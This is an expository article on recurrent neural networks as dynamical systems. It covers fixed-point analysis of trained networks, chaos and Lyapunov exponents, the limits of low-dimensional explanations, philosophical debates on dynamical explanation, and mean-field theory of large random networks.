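# Chaotic and High-Dimensional Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks, and the Limits of Low-Dimensional Explanation

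## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

In a recurrent neural network, units feed their activity back into one another, so the network's activity at each moment depends on its activity a moment earlier. This gives the network a form of memory, which a feedforward network lacks because it maps each input to an output and retains nothing. Engineers have used recurrent networks to process speech and text, and neuroscientists use them as models of the cortex, whose neurons also have many recurrent connections.

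The loop also makes the network a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities together with a rule for how they change over time. Researchers who want to explain a trained network usually borrow concepts from the existing mathematics of such systems. They look for a few states at which the activity comes to rest, or for a line or surface to which it keeps returning, and they describe the computation as movement among these structures. This method works well for many small networks with simple tasks, but less well for networks whose activity is chaotic or spreads over many dimensions.

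### The rate network

Much of the theory concerns one simple model, the rate network. It has $N$ units, and the activation $x_i$ of unit $i$ obeys

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\tanh(x_j) + \sum_k B_{ik}\,u_k(t),$$

or, in short, $dx/dt = -x + J\tanh(x) + \text{input}$. The term $-x_i$ is a leak: a unit that receives nothing loses about 63 per cent of its activation in each unit of time. $J_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$, positive if $j$ excites $i$ and negative if $j$ inhibits it. The function tanh squeezes any activation into the range from −1 to 1. In the neuroscientific reading, $x_i$ resembles a neuron's membrane potential and $\tanh(x_i)$ its firing rate (relative to some baseline, since a real rate cannot be negative). The $u_k(t)$ are external inputs, and $B$ holds the weights that carry them to the units. The output is a linear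 readout, $z = \sum_i w_i \tanh(x_i)$, which is just a weighted sum of the units' activities.

*Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013), which introduced the fixed-point analysis of trained networks, uses this form. Other researchers put the weighted sum inside the nonlinearity. The choice matters little, because a change of variables turns one form into the other (Beer, 2021, *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*). Most recurrent networks in machine learning update in discrete steps, using a rule that maps the current state and input to the next state. The same concepts apply to them with small changes.

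### Two units on a sheet of paper

The state of the network is the list of all $N$ activations at one moment. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, adopt a definition in which the state and the present input together determine what happens next, with no need to know the past. If each unit has its own axis, a state is a point in an $N$-dimensional space called the state space. Over time, the point traces a path called the trajectory.

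With two units the state space is a sheet of paper. Suppose that the units inhibit each other with weight −2 and receive no input:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 - 2\tanh(x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 - 2\tanh(x_1).$$

The equations give a direction and a speed at each point of the plane, so one can draw arrows across it and follow them to see how the state changes. The speed is zero at three points, called fixed points because the dynamics leave those states unchanged. One is the origin, where both units are silent. The others are (1.915, −1.915) and (−1.915, 1.915), where one unit is high and holds the other low.

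If the network starts anywhere on the side of the sheet where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, it ends with unit 1 high; from the other side it ends with unit 2 high. Both of these fixed points are stable, because the state returns to them after a small push. The origin is a saddle. States exactly on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ slide into it, but the slightest imbalance sends the state off towards one of the stable points. The circuit makes a crude decision about which unit started ahead, and the diagonal that runs through the saddle is the boundary between the two outcomes. (A fixed point from which the state departs in every direction is a repeller.)

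An attractor is a set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. A stable fixed point is the simplest example. Another is a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby trajectories, so the activity settles into an oscillation with a fixed amplitude and period. Brown University's course notes *Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Network 2* describe a two-unit network with a limit cycle. Its excitatory unit excites itself with strength $a$ and also excites an inhibitory unit, which inhibits both. At $a = 2$, small disturbances of the silent state spiral back to it. When $a$ exceeds 6, the silent state becomes unstable, so small disturbances spiral outward and the activity settles into a steady oscillation.

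An attractor can also be a manifold, which is a smooth line, ring, sheet or higher-dimensional surface. In a continuous attractor, the state moves toward the manifold from all sides and stays at rest wherever it lands. A ring suits a quantity like the direction of an animal's head, an example in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023), because angles wrap around and each point on the ring can store one angle. A perturbation off the ring fades, but one along it persists and changes the stored angle.

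Researchers use the word "attractor" loosely here. The best-known example is the "line attractor" in networks that weigh evidence for a decision. In *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2026) reanalysed such a network of 100 units and found a one-dimensional manifold attached to a stable fixed point. The state moves along the line towards that point, but so slowly that the network behaves almost like a true line attractor for the length of a trial.

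### What happens to a small disturbance

Whether a fixed point is stable depends on what the network does with a small displacement $v$ away from it. Close to a fixed point $x^*$ the curves of the tanh functions look straight, and the displacement approximately obeys a linear equation,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = A\,v, \qquad A_{ij} = J_{ij}\left(1 - \tanh^2 x_j^*\right) \text{ with 1 subtracted on the diagonal.}$$

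The matrix $A$ is the Jacobian. The factor in brackets is the slope of tanh at the current activation of unit $j$. It equals 1 for a unit with zero activation and approaches 0 as the unit saturates, so a saturated unit passes on almost none of a disturbance. The Jacobian therefore varies with the state, even though the weights are fixed.

A Jacobian has eigenvectors, directions in which a displacement grows or shrinks without turning, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets the rate: after a time $t$ the displacement has changed by the factor $e^{\lambda t}$. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe a rotation in a plane, whose size changes at the rate of their real part. A negative real part means that the disturbance dies out, a positive one that it grows. If the real part is zero, the linear equation predicts that the disturbance persists unchanged, as it does along a continuous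 attractor; at an isolated fixed point the neglected curvature then decides the matter. (In discrete time the magnitude of the eigenvalue plays this role, with 1 as the dividing line.)

For the mutually inhibiting pair, the Jacobian at the origin has −1 on the diagonal and −2 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1, for a difference between the units, and −3, for a change they share. Differences grow and shared changes decay, so the origin is a saddle. At the two stable points, both units are near saturation, the slope of tanh is only 0.083, and the eigenvalues are about −0.83 and −1.17. In the excitatory-inhibitory network, the silent state has a complex pair of eigenvalues with real part $(a-6)/4$, so the behaviour changes at $a = 6$. These are instances of general rules that Beer sets out. A limit cycle typically appears or disappears when a complex pair crosses zero real part, and fixed points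 typically appear or merge when a single real eigenvalue passes through zero.

A linearisation is accurate only near the point where it is made. Under the linear equation at the origin, the difference between the two inhibiting units would grow without bound, but in the real network it stops at 3.83, with one unit at 1.915 and the other at −1.915. Marraffa and colleagues stress that the neighbourhood where the linear picture holds can never contain two isolated fixed points, a limit cycle or a chaotic attractor. An explanation of the whole network therefore has to join several local pictures, usually by following trajectories from one to the next. Finding the fixed points of a large network, where nobody can draw the arrows, is a separate numerical problem.

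### Looking at a thousand dimensions

The state space of a thousand units has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers usually apply principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the states along the first two or three directions shows a projection of the trajectory. If those directions carry nearly all the variance, researchers call the activity low-dimensional.

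Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance to the computation. Sussillo and Barak plotted a memory network of 1,000 units on three principal components and could see its stored states clearly, but the input pulses that switched the memory pushed the state along other directions, which they could see only after adding the input's axis to the plot. Curvature can also inflate the dimension count. A limit cycle is one-dimensional, but if it winds enough it can need dozens of principal components. The count also depends on which variables are analyzed, as Clark (2026) notes of principal component analysis generally in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, so activations and firing rates from the same network can give different answers.

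### Chaos

A continuous-time network of two units with constant input cannot be chaotic. Each state has exactly one future, so trajectories cannot cross, and a bounded curve in a plane that cannot cross itself must approach fixed points or a loop. With three or more units, a trajectory can stay within bounds and never repeat.

Chaos is bounded, deterministic activity in which tiny differences in state grow exponentially. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, demonstrate it by simulating two copies of a network of 5,000 units. The copies have the same random weights and receive the same weak noise, but their starting states differ by a tiny random displacement. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance $g^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units and $g$, here set to 2, controls how strongly the units act on each other. The activity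 of the two copies stays nearly identical for a while, then diverges completely. Each time the distance between them passes a threshold, Helias and Dahmen reset the second copy to the state of the first plus a new small displacement, and the distance grows in much the same way every time.

The rate of that growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$. For a very small initial difference $v(0)$,

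$$|v(t)| \approx |v(0)|\,e^{\lambda_1 t}.$$

The largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1$, resembles the eigenvalue at a fixed point, except that it averages over the Jacobians of all the states along the trajectory. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 per unit of time, a small difference between two states grows tenfold every 23 time units, so measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 138 time units. With constant input, a network whose largest exponent is negative settles at a fixed point. On a limit cycle the largest exponent is zero, because a shift along the loop neither grows nor fades. A positive exponent means chaos. A network of $N$ units has $N$ exponents, one for each independent direction, and the full set gives much more information about the activity than the largest alone.

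The state cannot grow without bound because tanh saturates. Saturation limits the input a unit can receive from the others, and the leak pulls the unit's state back when it exceeds that limit. Nearby trajectories therefore separate within a region of fixed size, so the dynamics must repeatedly fold that region over on itself.

### Inputs, weights and activity

The networks above mostly ran without external input. Their dynamics were then autonomous, meaning that the rule that moves the state does not change with time. When the input varies, the dynamics are input-driven, and the direction in which the state moves from a given point changes over time. A fixed point then lasts only while the input stays constant.

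Many laboratory tasks avoid this difficulty because their inputs are constant for stretches. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) treats each stretch as a separate autonomous system with its own fixed points. In one task, a network of 256 units must store a direction through a delay and then report it. During the delay, the state sits on an approximate ring attractor orthogonal to the readout, so the memory does not affect the output. A change of input then rotates the ring so that the stored direction reaches the output. When Driscoll and colleagues moved the input from one setting to the other in small steps, they found a ring at every step, which is good evidence that the network reuses one structure. Fixed points change far more abruptly in the decision network of Marraffa and colleagues, where they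 appear or vanish in pairs four times as the sensory input moves through a narrow range around zero. For an input that changes quickly and continuously, like speech, the analyst has to hold the input fixed at chosen values, and the dynamics found there may not explain how the network behaves as the input changes.

A network can be called low-dimensional because of its weights or its activity. The dimension of the weight matrix is its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to write it down, while the dimension of the activity is the number of directions in which the state varies. Either can be high while the other is low. Random weights have full rank, yet below $g = 1$ the activity of a large random network without input decays to silence, a single point. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*,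 added a small structured part to random weights and obtained low-dimensional dynamics that they could infer from the connectivity.

*High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2025) gives the opposite case, a network whose weights are dominated by a single pattern but whose activity is high-dimensional. The network is linear, with weights $W = c\,uu^{\top}$ plus a weak random part, where $c = -10$ and $u$ is a pattern of length 1. Each unit received independent noise. The response to a slowly changing input is roughly $(I-W)^{-1}$ times that input, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The strong feedback therefore divides input along $u$ by $1 - c = 11$, while input in other directions passes at nearly full strength. As a result, the activity was as high-dimensional as the noise, except that it had almost no component along $u$.

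Wan and Rosenbaum then replaced $uu^{\top}$ with $uv^{\top}$, where $v$ is orthogonal to $u$. The dominant pattern was as strong as before, but the network now amplified input along $v into activity along $u$. A single direction accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variance, and every other direction for less than 2 per cent. Their analysis covers activity near a stable fixed point, and a low-rank network without external input stays low-dimensional. Even so, the rank of the weights does not by itself determine the dimension of activity driven by external input.

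Large networks also have fixed points like those of the two-unit network, and these can explain a great deal when the state settles on them or lingers nearby. A chaotic trajectory never settles, and even without chaos a network can have fixed points and not rely on them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a network that had learned to accumulate evidence but whose activity did not run along fixed or slow points. It had unstable fixed points with oscillating modes, but did not use them, at least directly, to remember the total. Finding a fixed point therefore does not show that the network uses it for the computation. It is also unclear how much a few fixed points or a surface can explain when activity is chaotic or spreads over too many dimensions to plot.

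## What a low-dimensional explanation claims

To judge whether fixed points explain a network's computation, we need to know how researchers find them and what they claim about them. In a network of two units, researchers can solve the equations for the fixed points. In a large network, simulating forward in time leads to stable fixed points, and simulating backward leads to repellers. Neither method finds saddles, which often determine where the network's state goes next. Sussillo and Barak devised a search that finds all three types.

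### Searching for places where the dynamics stop

Write the network's equations as $dx/dt = F(x)$, so that $F(x)$ is the velocity at state $x$. The search minimises

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2,$$

half the squared speed, which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The analyst records states while the network performs its task, picks a few hundred at random, and lets a standard optimiser move each one in whatever direction lowers $q$. The next step is to compute the Jacobian at every point found and to piece the computation together from the local linear pictures. Because the starting states come from real trajectories, the search concentrates on the part of state space that the network uses, though nothing guarantees that it finds every fixed point there.

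Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2.$$

The velocity is zero at $(1, \tfrac12)$, at $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and at the origin. Both eigenvalues at the two outer points are −1, so these are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle. At the state (0.2, 0.1) the velocity is (0.096, 0), and the system moves from there to the attractor at $(1, \tfrac12)$, but gradient descent on $q$ from the same state leads to the origin. Near a fixed point, $q$ is approximately $\tfrac12|Av|^2$, where $A$ is the Jacobian and $v$ the displacement. This is positive whether the displacement would grow or shrink under the dynamics, so a saddle of the dynamics is a local minimum of $q$.

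A linear approximation can be useful even where the dynamics do not stop. Near any state $x_s$, the displacement $v$ approximately obeys $dv/dt = F(x_s) + Av$. The linear term $Av$ is informative where it is larger than both the velocity $F(x_s)$ and the neglected higher-order terms. At a fixed point, $F(x_s)$ is zero, so every small enough displacement meets this condition. At a slow point, the displacement must also be large enough for $Av$ to exceed $F(x_s)$, so the linear term is informative in a ring-shaped region around the point.

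The second small example in the paper has a slow point and, for some settings, no fixed point at all:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac14 + a\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2.$$

When $a$ is negative there are two fixed points. They merge at $a = 0$ and vanish when $a$ is positive, but the speed still has a local minimum at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12 + \tfrac{a}{2})$, and the search can end there. The Jacobian at that point has eigenvalues −2 and 0, so trajectories converge in one direction and then move slowly along the other. For small $a$ the passage takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ time units, which is 63 when $a = 0.01$. In a task that lasts 20 units, this slow point hardly differs from a real fixed point.

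### An averaging network and a sine-wave network

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two pulses it had received. Each pulse lasted one second and had a random height between −1 and 1, and the next one followed 5 to 30 seconds later. The network had to remember two numbers, so an ideal solution would be a plane of fixed points, with a direction for each number. The trained network had an approximate version of this: a two-dimensional surface of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 quickly decaying modes. Two fixed points on the surface organise a very slow drift, which Sussillo and Barak made visible by running the network for 1,000 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds for a normal trial.

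They then measured how much of the computation the slow points capture. At each time step they found the nearest of 2,000 slow points and updated the state with that point's linear dynamics instead of the network's own. After a new pulse, the network has to store the new value as the latest and shift the old latest value to previous. The mean squared difference between the linear system and the network was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for shifting the old one, so typical errors were about 0.08 and 0.27 on pulses that range from −1 to 1. That is good for the new pulse and rough for the old one. (The trained network's own output had a mean squared error of about $10^{-7}$.) The test was also easier for the linear system because the full network simulated the second during which the pulse was on. It therefore covers how the network settles after a pulse, but not how the pulse gets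 in.

The method predicts the frequencies of the sine-wave generator, although the network's activity stays far from any fixed point. The network had 200 units and received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies, between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit time. It had to produce a sine wave of amplitude 1 at that frequency. For every input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the orbit, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The four slowest oscillations had a second fixed point outside the orbit, which Sussillo and Barak set aside. The two unstable eigenvalues form a complex pair, and the imaginary part, which sets the speed of rotation, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. Along the orbits, the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one.

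This is a surprisingly good result for a linearisation so far from its base point, but it explains only the wave's frequency, not its amplitude. A linear system with an unstable pair of eigenvalues spirals outward forever, so the nonlinear terms that the linearisation omits must be holding the wave at a height of 1.

Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with higher-dimensional problems. They expected the answer to depend on the task, because the inputs and the task definition influence how many dimensions the activity occupies.

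### Several claims in one

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers should spell out the steps that lead from an interpretability method's results to a claim about mechanism. Going from a plot of slow points to an explanation of a network takes at least four such steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

The most visible claim is the geometric one, that trajectories stay near a surface with few dimensions. This holds for the averaging network between pulses, because activity decays along 98 of its 100 directions. It can fail in a large random network with strong coupling, where chaotic activity may spread over a number of dimensions that grows with the number of units.

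Even if states stay near a surface, their position on it predicts the future well only if any two states with the same reduced coordinates go on to nearly the same place. In the system $dx/dt = -x + 50y$ and $dy/dt = -y$, where $y$ is always tiny, an analyst who ranks directions by variance will keep $x$ and drop $y$. But a state that starts at $x = 0$, $y = 0$ stays there, while one that starts at $x = 0$, $y = 0.02$ rises to $x = 0.37$ before it decays. This transient amplification breaks the forecast even though $x$ captures nearly all the variance.

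A reduction can also forecast undisturbed activity well but mispredict the effect of a push. For example, a network with no memory of its own could simply follow a slow, smooth, two-dimensional input. Its states would trace out a plane, much as in the averaging network, and recent positions on the plane would predict the next ones. A push along the plane makes a lasting change to the value stored in the averaging network, whereas the input-driven network returns to the state set by its input. Recordings of the two networks without a push could look alike, and the same problem affects models that researchers fit to recorded brain activity.

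A low-dimensional explanation also claims that the structure performs the task the network was trained for. The evidence-accumulating network described earlier had unstable fixed points that it apparently did not use to remember the total. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained recurrent networks to classify what a user wants from a sentence. The sentences ended in separate outer regions of a low-dimensional manifold, aligned with the readout weights, but the number and type of fixed points varied with the network's parameters and the kind of recurrent unit. If networks can solve the same task with different sets of fixed points, the outer regions probably explain more about how they solve it than the fixed points do.

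### Networks with too few fixed points, or too many pieces

When a network is driven by noise, its fixed points can correspond even less closely to its task. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained networks to reproduce the statistics of hidden Markov models, which switch at random among a few hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks had 150 units and received random noise as input. With the noise off, they had a single fixed point, not the stable fixed point for each hidden state that one might expect. With the noise on, the network's state moved around closed orbits, passing slowly through regions that each favoured one output and quickly between them.

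The Jacobian at the lone fixed point reveals little about this. Torre and colleagues started short simulations from many places and measured how long the network's preferred output lasted. The dynamics were locally stable where it lasted more than eight steps. Where it lasted between two and eight, a few directions were unstable, and noise could push the state into a fast transition. In a network that emulated a two-state model, they traced the start of these transitions to two groups of three units. Silencing these units trapped the state in its current slow region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Doing the same to control units did not disrupt the switching. This is better evidence on interventions than Sussillo and Barak had for the averaging network, though it concerns a small network whose orbits lie close to a plane.

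Another weakness of the original method is that the linear pieces of a tanh network are approximations with no sharp borders. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use networks in which most units are linear and a few are ReLUs, which keep positive inputs and set negative ones to zero. Each on-off pattern of the ReLUs defines a region of state space where the dynamics are exactly linear apart from a constant. Under mild conditions, a region has at most one fixed point, and a formula gives its position without a search. A network that reproduces $Q$ separate fixed points therefore needs at least $Q$ regions, and so at least $\log_2 Q$ ReLUs.

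Small networks of this kind are hard to train directly. Tamura and Tanaka trained networks with ten ReLUs, made some of the ReLUs linear as long as no two regions with fixed points merged, and then retrained the result. On a chaotic system with five fixed points, this raised the rate at which they obtained a minimal model from about 23 to 82 per cent. So a chaotic system can have a compact explanation, at least when it has only three variables, as this one does. With nine fixed points the rate was only 8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for direct training. For a different chaotic system with five fixed points, the example that Tamura and Tanaka show needed a sixth region without a fixed point, and the retrained models put only 22 per cent of the fixed points in the right places.

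### Does a dynamical law explain, or only describe?

Even when a reduction passes all of these tests, philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether it explains anything. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism behind it, and the equations linking those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. On their view, a model that doesn't meet this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon.

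To meet this demand, a model has to reveal only some of the mechanism, and *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) points out that more detail does not always make an explanation better. The paper also distinguishes explaining an event from explaining the law that the event follows. The ideal gas law can explain why a balloon popped when someone heated it, but it cannot explain why gases obey that law.

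Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, use a different standard, by which a model suffices as an explanation if it describes the phenomenon accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In one of their examples, two people sit face to face and move their fingers up and down. Their movements synchronise when their eyes are open and drift apart when they are shut. A model with one parameter, the state of the eyes, describes this without including retinas or muscles. Chemero and Silberstein add that strong nonlinearity makes it hard to decompose a system into parts, as mechanistic explanation requires. They are pluralists, however, and think the same system can have both a dynamical and a mechanistic explanation. Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, also argues against treating all dynamical models alike, since some of them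 describe mechanisms.

The averaging network is a good case for trying both standards, because its builders know every weight. The reduced variables are the latest pulse and the previous one. Sussillo and Barak decoded each of them as a weighted sum of all 100 activations, so neither belongs to a particular unit. If parts have to be units, the account fails Kaplan and Craver's test. But they also allow organisational features, and the two slow directions are strictly features of the mechanism, since anyone can calculate them from the weights and the state through the Jacobian. That seems just enough to pass, although the calculation does not show which pattern of connections cancels the leak along those two directions but not the other 98.

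By Chemero and Silberstein's standard, the account does well on the circumstances that Sussillo and Barak varied most, the pulses and the starting states. It does worse when the network changes. Sussillo and Barak added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights. The network still worked, with an average squared error below 0.01, but its output drifted. The plane was in about the same place, and the motion along it was faster. One cannot predict the speedup from the two reduced variables, because they do not include the weights, so Sussillo and Barak had to run the search again on the altered network. The choice of standard therefore matters in practice, since anyone who wants to know what would happen if the connections were different needs the mapping that Kaplan and Craver ask for.

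The same experiment gives some support to a third view. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (Ross, 2014) argues that a model from dynamical neuroscience can explain as a "minimal model", by showing that a behaviour common to many systems does not depend on the details in which they differ. The plane persisted after small random changes to the network's connections, but all the altered networks were made from one trained network.

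*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that low-dimensional population variables can be causes even though mapping variables onto single neurons will fail, since many cortical neurons respond to mixtures of them. A population variable counts as a cause if changing it while holding the others fixed changes the outcome. In the averaging network, this could be tested by pushing the state along different directions. A push along the direction that stores the latest pulse should shift the reported average by half the change in the stored value, and the shift should last. A push along any of the 98 decaying directions should fade and leave the average unchanged. Sussillo and Barak came close to this test when they started the network from slow points across the plane and found that it barely moved in the time of a normal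 trial. Otherwise they displaced the state only with input pulses, which the network had already received in training.

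## Chaos in large random networks, and what a theory of the typical network explains

Sussillo and Barak trained their averaging network on a task, so they could interpret its slow points as parts of a solution. A network with random, untrained connections has no task, but physicists can still calculate a good deal about it without examining any single connection, including the coupling strength at which it becomes chaotic. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, replaces the whole network with one typical unit.

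### One unit in place of thousands

The model comes from *Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988). It is the rate network of $N$ tanh units without external input. Each weight $J_{ij}$ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, and no unit connects to itself. Individual weights are small, typically about 0.015 in magnitude in a network of 10,000 units with $g = 1.5$, but each unit sums so many weighted inputs that the total stays about the same size however large the network is.

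The short 1988 letter left out much of the derivation, as Helias and Dahmen point out. *Functional methods for disordered neural networks* (Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs it in full using field theory. *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2009) gives a shorter version that relies on little more than the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many small independent quantities approximately follows a normal distribution.

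The theory starts from the input that unit $i$ receives from all the others,

$$\eta_i(t) = \sum_{j} J_{ij}\tanh(x_j(t)).$$

The input to unit $i$ is a sum of many small terms with random signs, so it should be Gaussian. However, the activities $x_j$ themselves depend on the weights, which could correlate the terms. A change in the activity of unit $i$ affects unit $j$ through $J_{ji}$, and the resulting change in unit $j$ affects unit $i$ through $J_{ij}$. These two weights are independent and have random signs, so the effects returning from the $N$ other units nearly cancel. In the limit of large $N$, the input to each unit has the statistics of Gaussian noise, unrelated to the input of any other unit, even though the network is deterministic once its weights are fixed.

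Gaussian noise with mean zero has only one property left to find, its autocorrelation, which is the average product of its values at two moments separated by a lag $\tau$. Multiplying the sum by itself at a later time produces terms with two different weights, which average to zero, and terms with a squared weight, each of which contributes $g^2/N$. The result is

$$\langle \eta(t)\,\eta(t+\tau)\rangle = g^2\,C(\tau), \qquad C(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \langle \tanh x_j(t)\,\tanh x_j(t+\tau)\rangle .$$

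So the autocorrelation of a unit's input is $g^2$ times the average autocorrelation of the units' outputs.

Every unit now obeys the same equation, $dx/dt = -x + \eta(t)$, with its own independent noise. Because this equation is linear, $x$ is Gaussian too. Let $c(\tau)$ be its autocorrelation and $c_0 = c(0)$ its variance. Writing the equation at two moments, multiplying and averaging gives

$$\frac{d^2c}{d\tau^2} = c - g^2\,C(\tau).$$

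The activations of a unit at two moments are jointly Gaussian with variance $c_0$ and covariance $c(\tau)$, so the average of $\tanh x \tanh x'$ is an integral that depends only on $c(\tau)$ and $c_0$. This closes the system, because the output statistics determine the input statistics, which determine the activation statistics, which in turn determine the output statistics. A single equation for $c(\tau)$, with $g$ as its only parameter, replaces the $N$ coupled equations.

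### A particle on a hill

The equation for $c$ has the form of Newton's law for a particle of unit mass, with $c$ as the particle's position and the lag $\tau$ as time:

$$\frac{d^2c}{d\tau^2} = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial c}, \qquad V(c;c_0) = -\frac{c^2}{2} + g^2\Big[\langle \Phi(x)\Phi(x')\rangle - \langle\Phi(x)\rangle^2\Big],$$

where $\Phi(x) = \ln\cosh x$ is the integral of tanh. The second bracketed term only shifts the potential so that $V(0;c_0) = 0$.

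The autocorrelation is smooth and symmetric in $\tau$, so the particle starts at $c_0$ with no velocity. In a chaotic state, a unit's activation now has no bearing on its activation in the distant future, so the particle must end at $c = 0$ and stay there. A frictionless particle that starts and ends at rest must start and end at the same height, so $V(c_0;c_0) = 0$. Solving this equation gives $c_0$. The shape of the hill depends on where the particle starts, which is why theorists call the solution self-consistent. At $g = 2$ the solution is $c_0 = 1.924$, so a typical activation is about 1.4 from zero, where tanh is strongly curved. Schücker and colleagues simulated a network of 5,000 units at this coupling strength, and its autocorrelation closely followed the predicted curve.

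The potential also shows why the network stops being silent at $g = 1$. For small activations tanh is nearly linear with slope 1, and the potential is roughly $(g^2-1)\,c^2/2$. If $g < 1$, this is a hill with its top at zero, and the saturation of tanh only makes it steeper. A particle that starts anywhere but the top rolls away forever, but an autocorrelation cannot grow without limit, so the only solution is $c = 0$, a silent network. If $g > 1$, the potential is a bowl when $c_0$ is small. As $c_0$ increases, saturation flattens the bottom of the bowl and then pushes it up into a low hilltop with a dip on either side. The chaotic solution occurs at the one value of $c_0$ for which the particle can start on the outer slope of a dip, roll through it and come to rest exactly on the hilltop.

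A particle can also sit motionless at the bottom of a dip. The autocorrelation is then constant, and the network is frozen in some pattern of activity. If the particle oscillates in the dip, the activity is periodic. Both kinds of solution satisfy the equations but are unstable, so a network started from random activity does not settle into them.

The Jacobian at the silent state, which is the weight matrix with 1 subtracted from each diagonal entry, gives the same threshold. In a large network the eigenvalues of the weight matrix spread evenly over a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane, so some of the Jacobian's eigenvalues have positive real parts once $g$ exceeds 1. Many directions become unstable almost at once, whereas a single eigenvalue determined stability in the two-unit network of the first section. At $g = 1.1$, about 1.6 per cent of all directions are unstable, or about 16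 in a network of 1,000 units.

### The Lyapunov exponent as an energy level

An autocorrelation that decays to zero does not by itself prove that the activity is chaotic, since noise would have the same effect. To settle this, theorists follow two copies of the network that start in nearly the same state, as Helias and Dahmen did in simulation. The correlation between the copies, for the first at time $t$ and the second at time $s$, obeys the same kind of equation as the autocorrelation. If the copies are nearly identical, it differs from $c(t-s)$ only by a small deviation. Suppose this deviation grows as $e^{\lambda(t+s)}$ with a profile $\psi$ that depends on the lag. Keeping only first-order terms gives

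$$-\frac{d^2\psi}{d\tau^2} - V''(c(\tau))\,\psi = E\,\psi, \qquad E = 1 - (1+\lambda)^2,$$

where $V''$ is the curvature of the potential at the particle's position. This is the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle in a well, and $E$ is its energy. The lowest energy $E_0$ gives the fastest growth, and so the largest Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda_1 = -1 + \sqrt{1-E_0}$. It is positive when $E_0$ is negative.

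The lowest energy, $E_0$, must be negative. Differentiating the particle's equation of motion with respect to $\tau$ shows that the slope $dc/d\tau$ solves the Schrödinger equation with energy zero. Since $c$ peaks at $\tau = 0$, its slope changes sign there. The lowest-energy solution of such an equation never changes sign, so another solution must have an energy below zero. This proves, without simulation, that the decaying autocorrelation always comes with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

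Just above the transition everything can be worked out on paper. Using the expansion of the potential by Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Kinetic energy in random recurrent neural networks*, and writing $\varepsilon = g-1$, one finds

$$V \approx -\tfrac{1}{6}\varepsilon^2c^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}c^4, \qquad c(\tau) \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\cosh(\varepsilon\tau/\sqrt{3})}.$$

The quantum well for this solution has exactly two bound levels, at energies $0$ and $-\varepsilon^2$. The lower one gives $\lambda_1 \approx \varepsilon^2/2$.

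| Quantity | Leading behaviour just above $g=1$ | Value at $g=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a unit's activation | $g-1$ | 0.1 |
| Correlation time of a unit | $\sqrt{3}/(g-1)$ | 17 |
| Mean squared speed of a unit | $(g-1)^3/3$ | 0.0003 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | $(g-1)^2/2$ | 0.005 |

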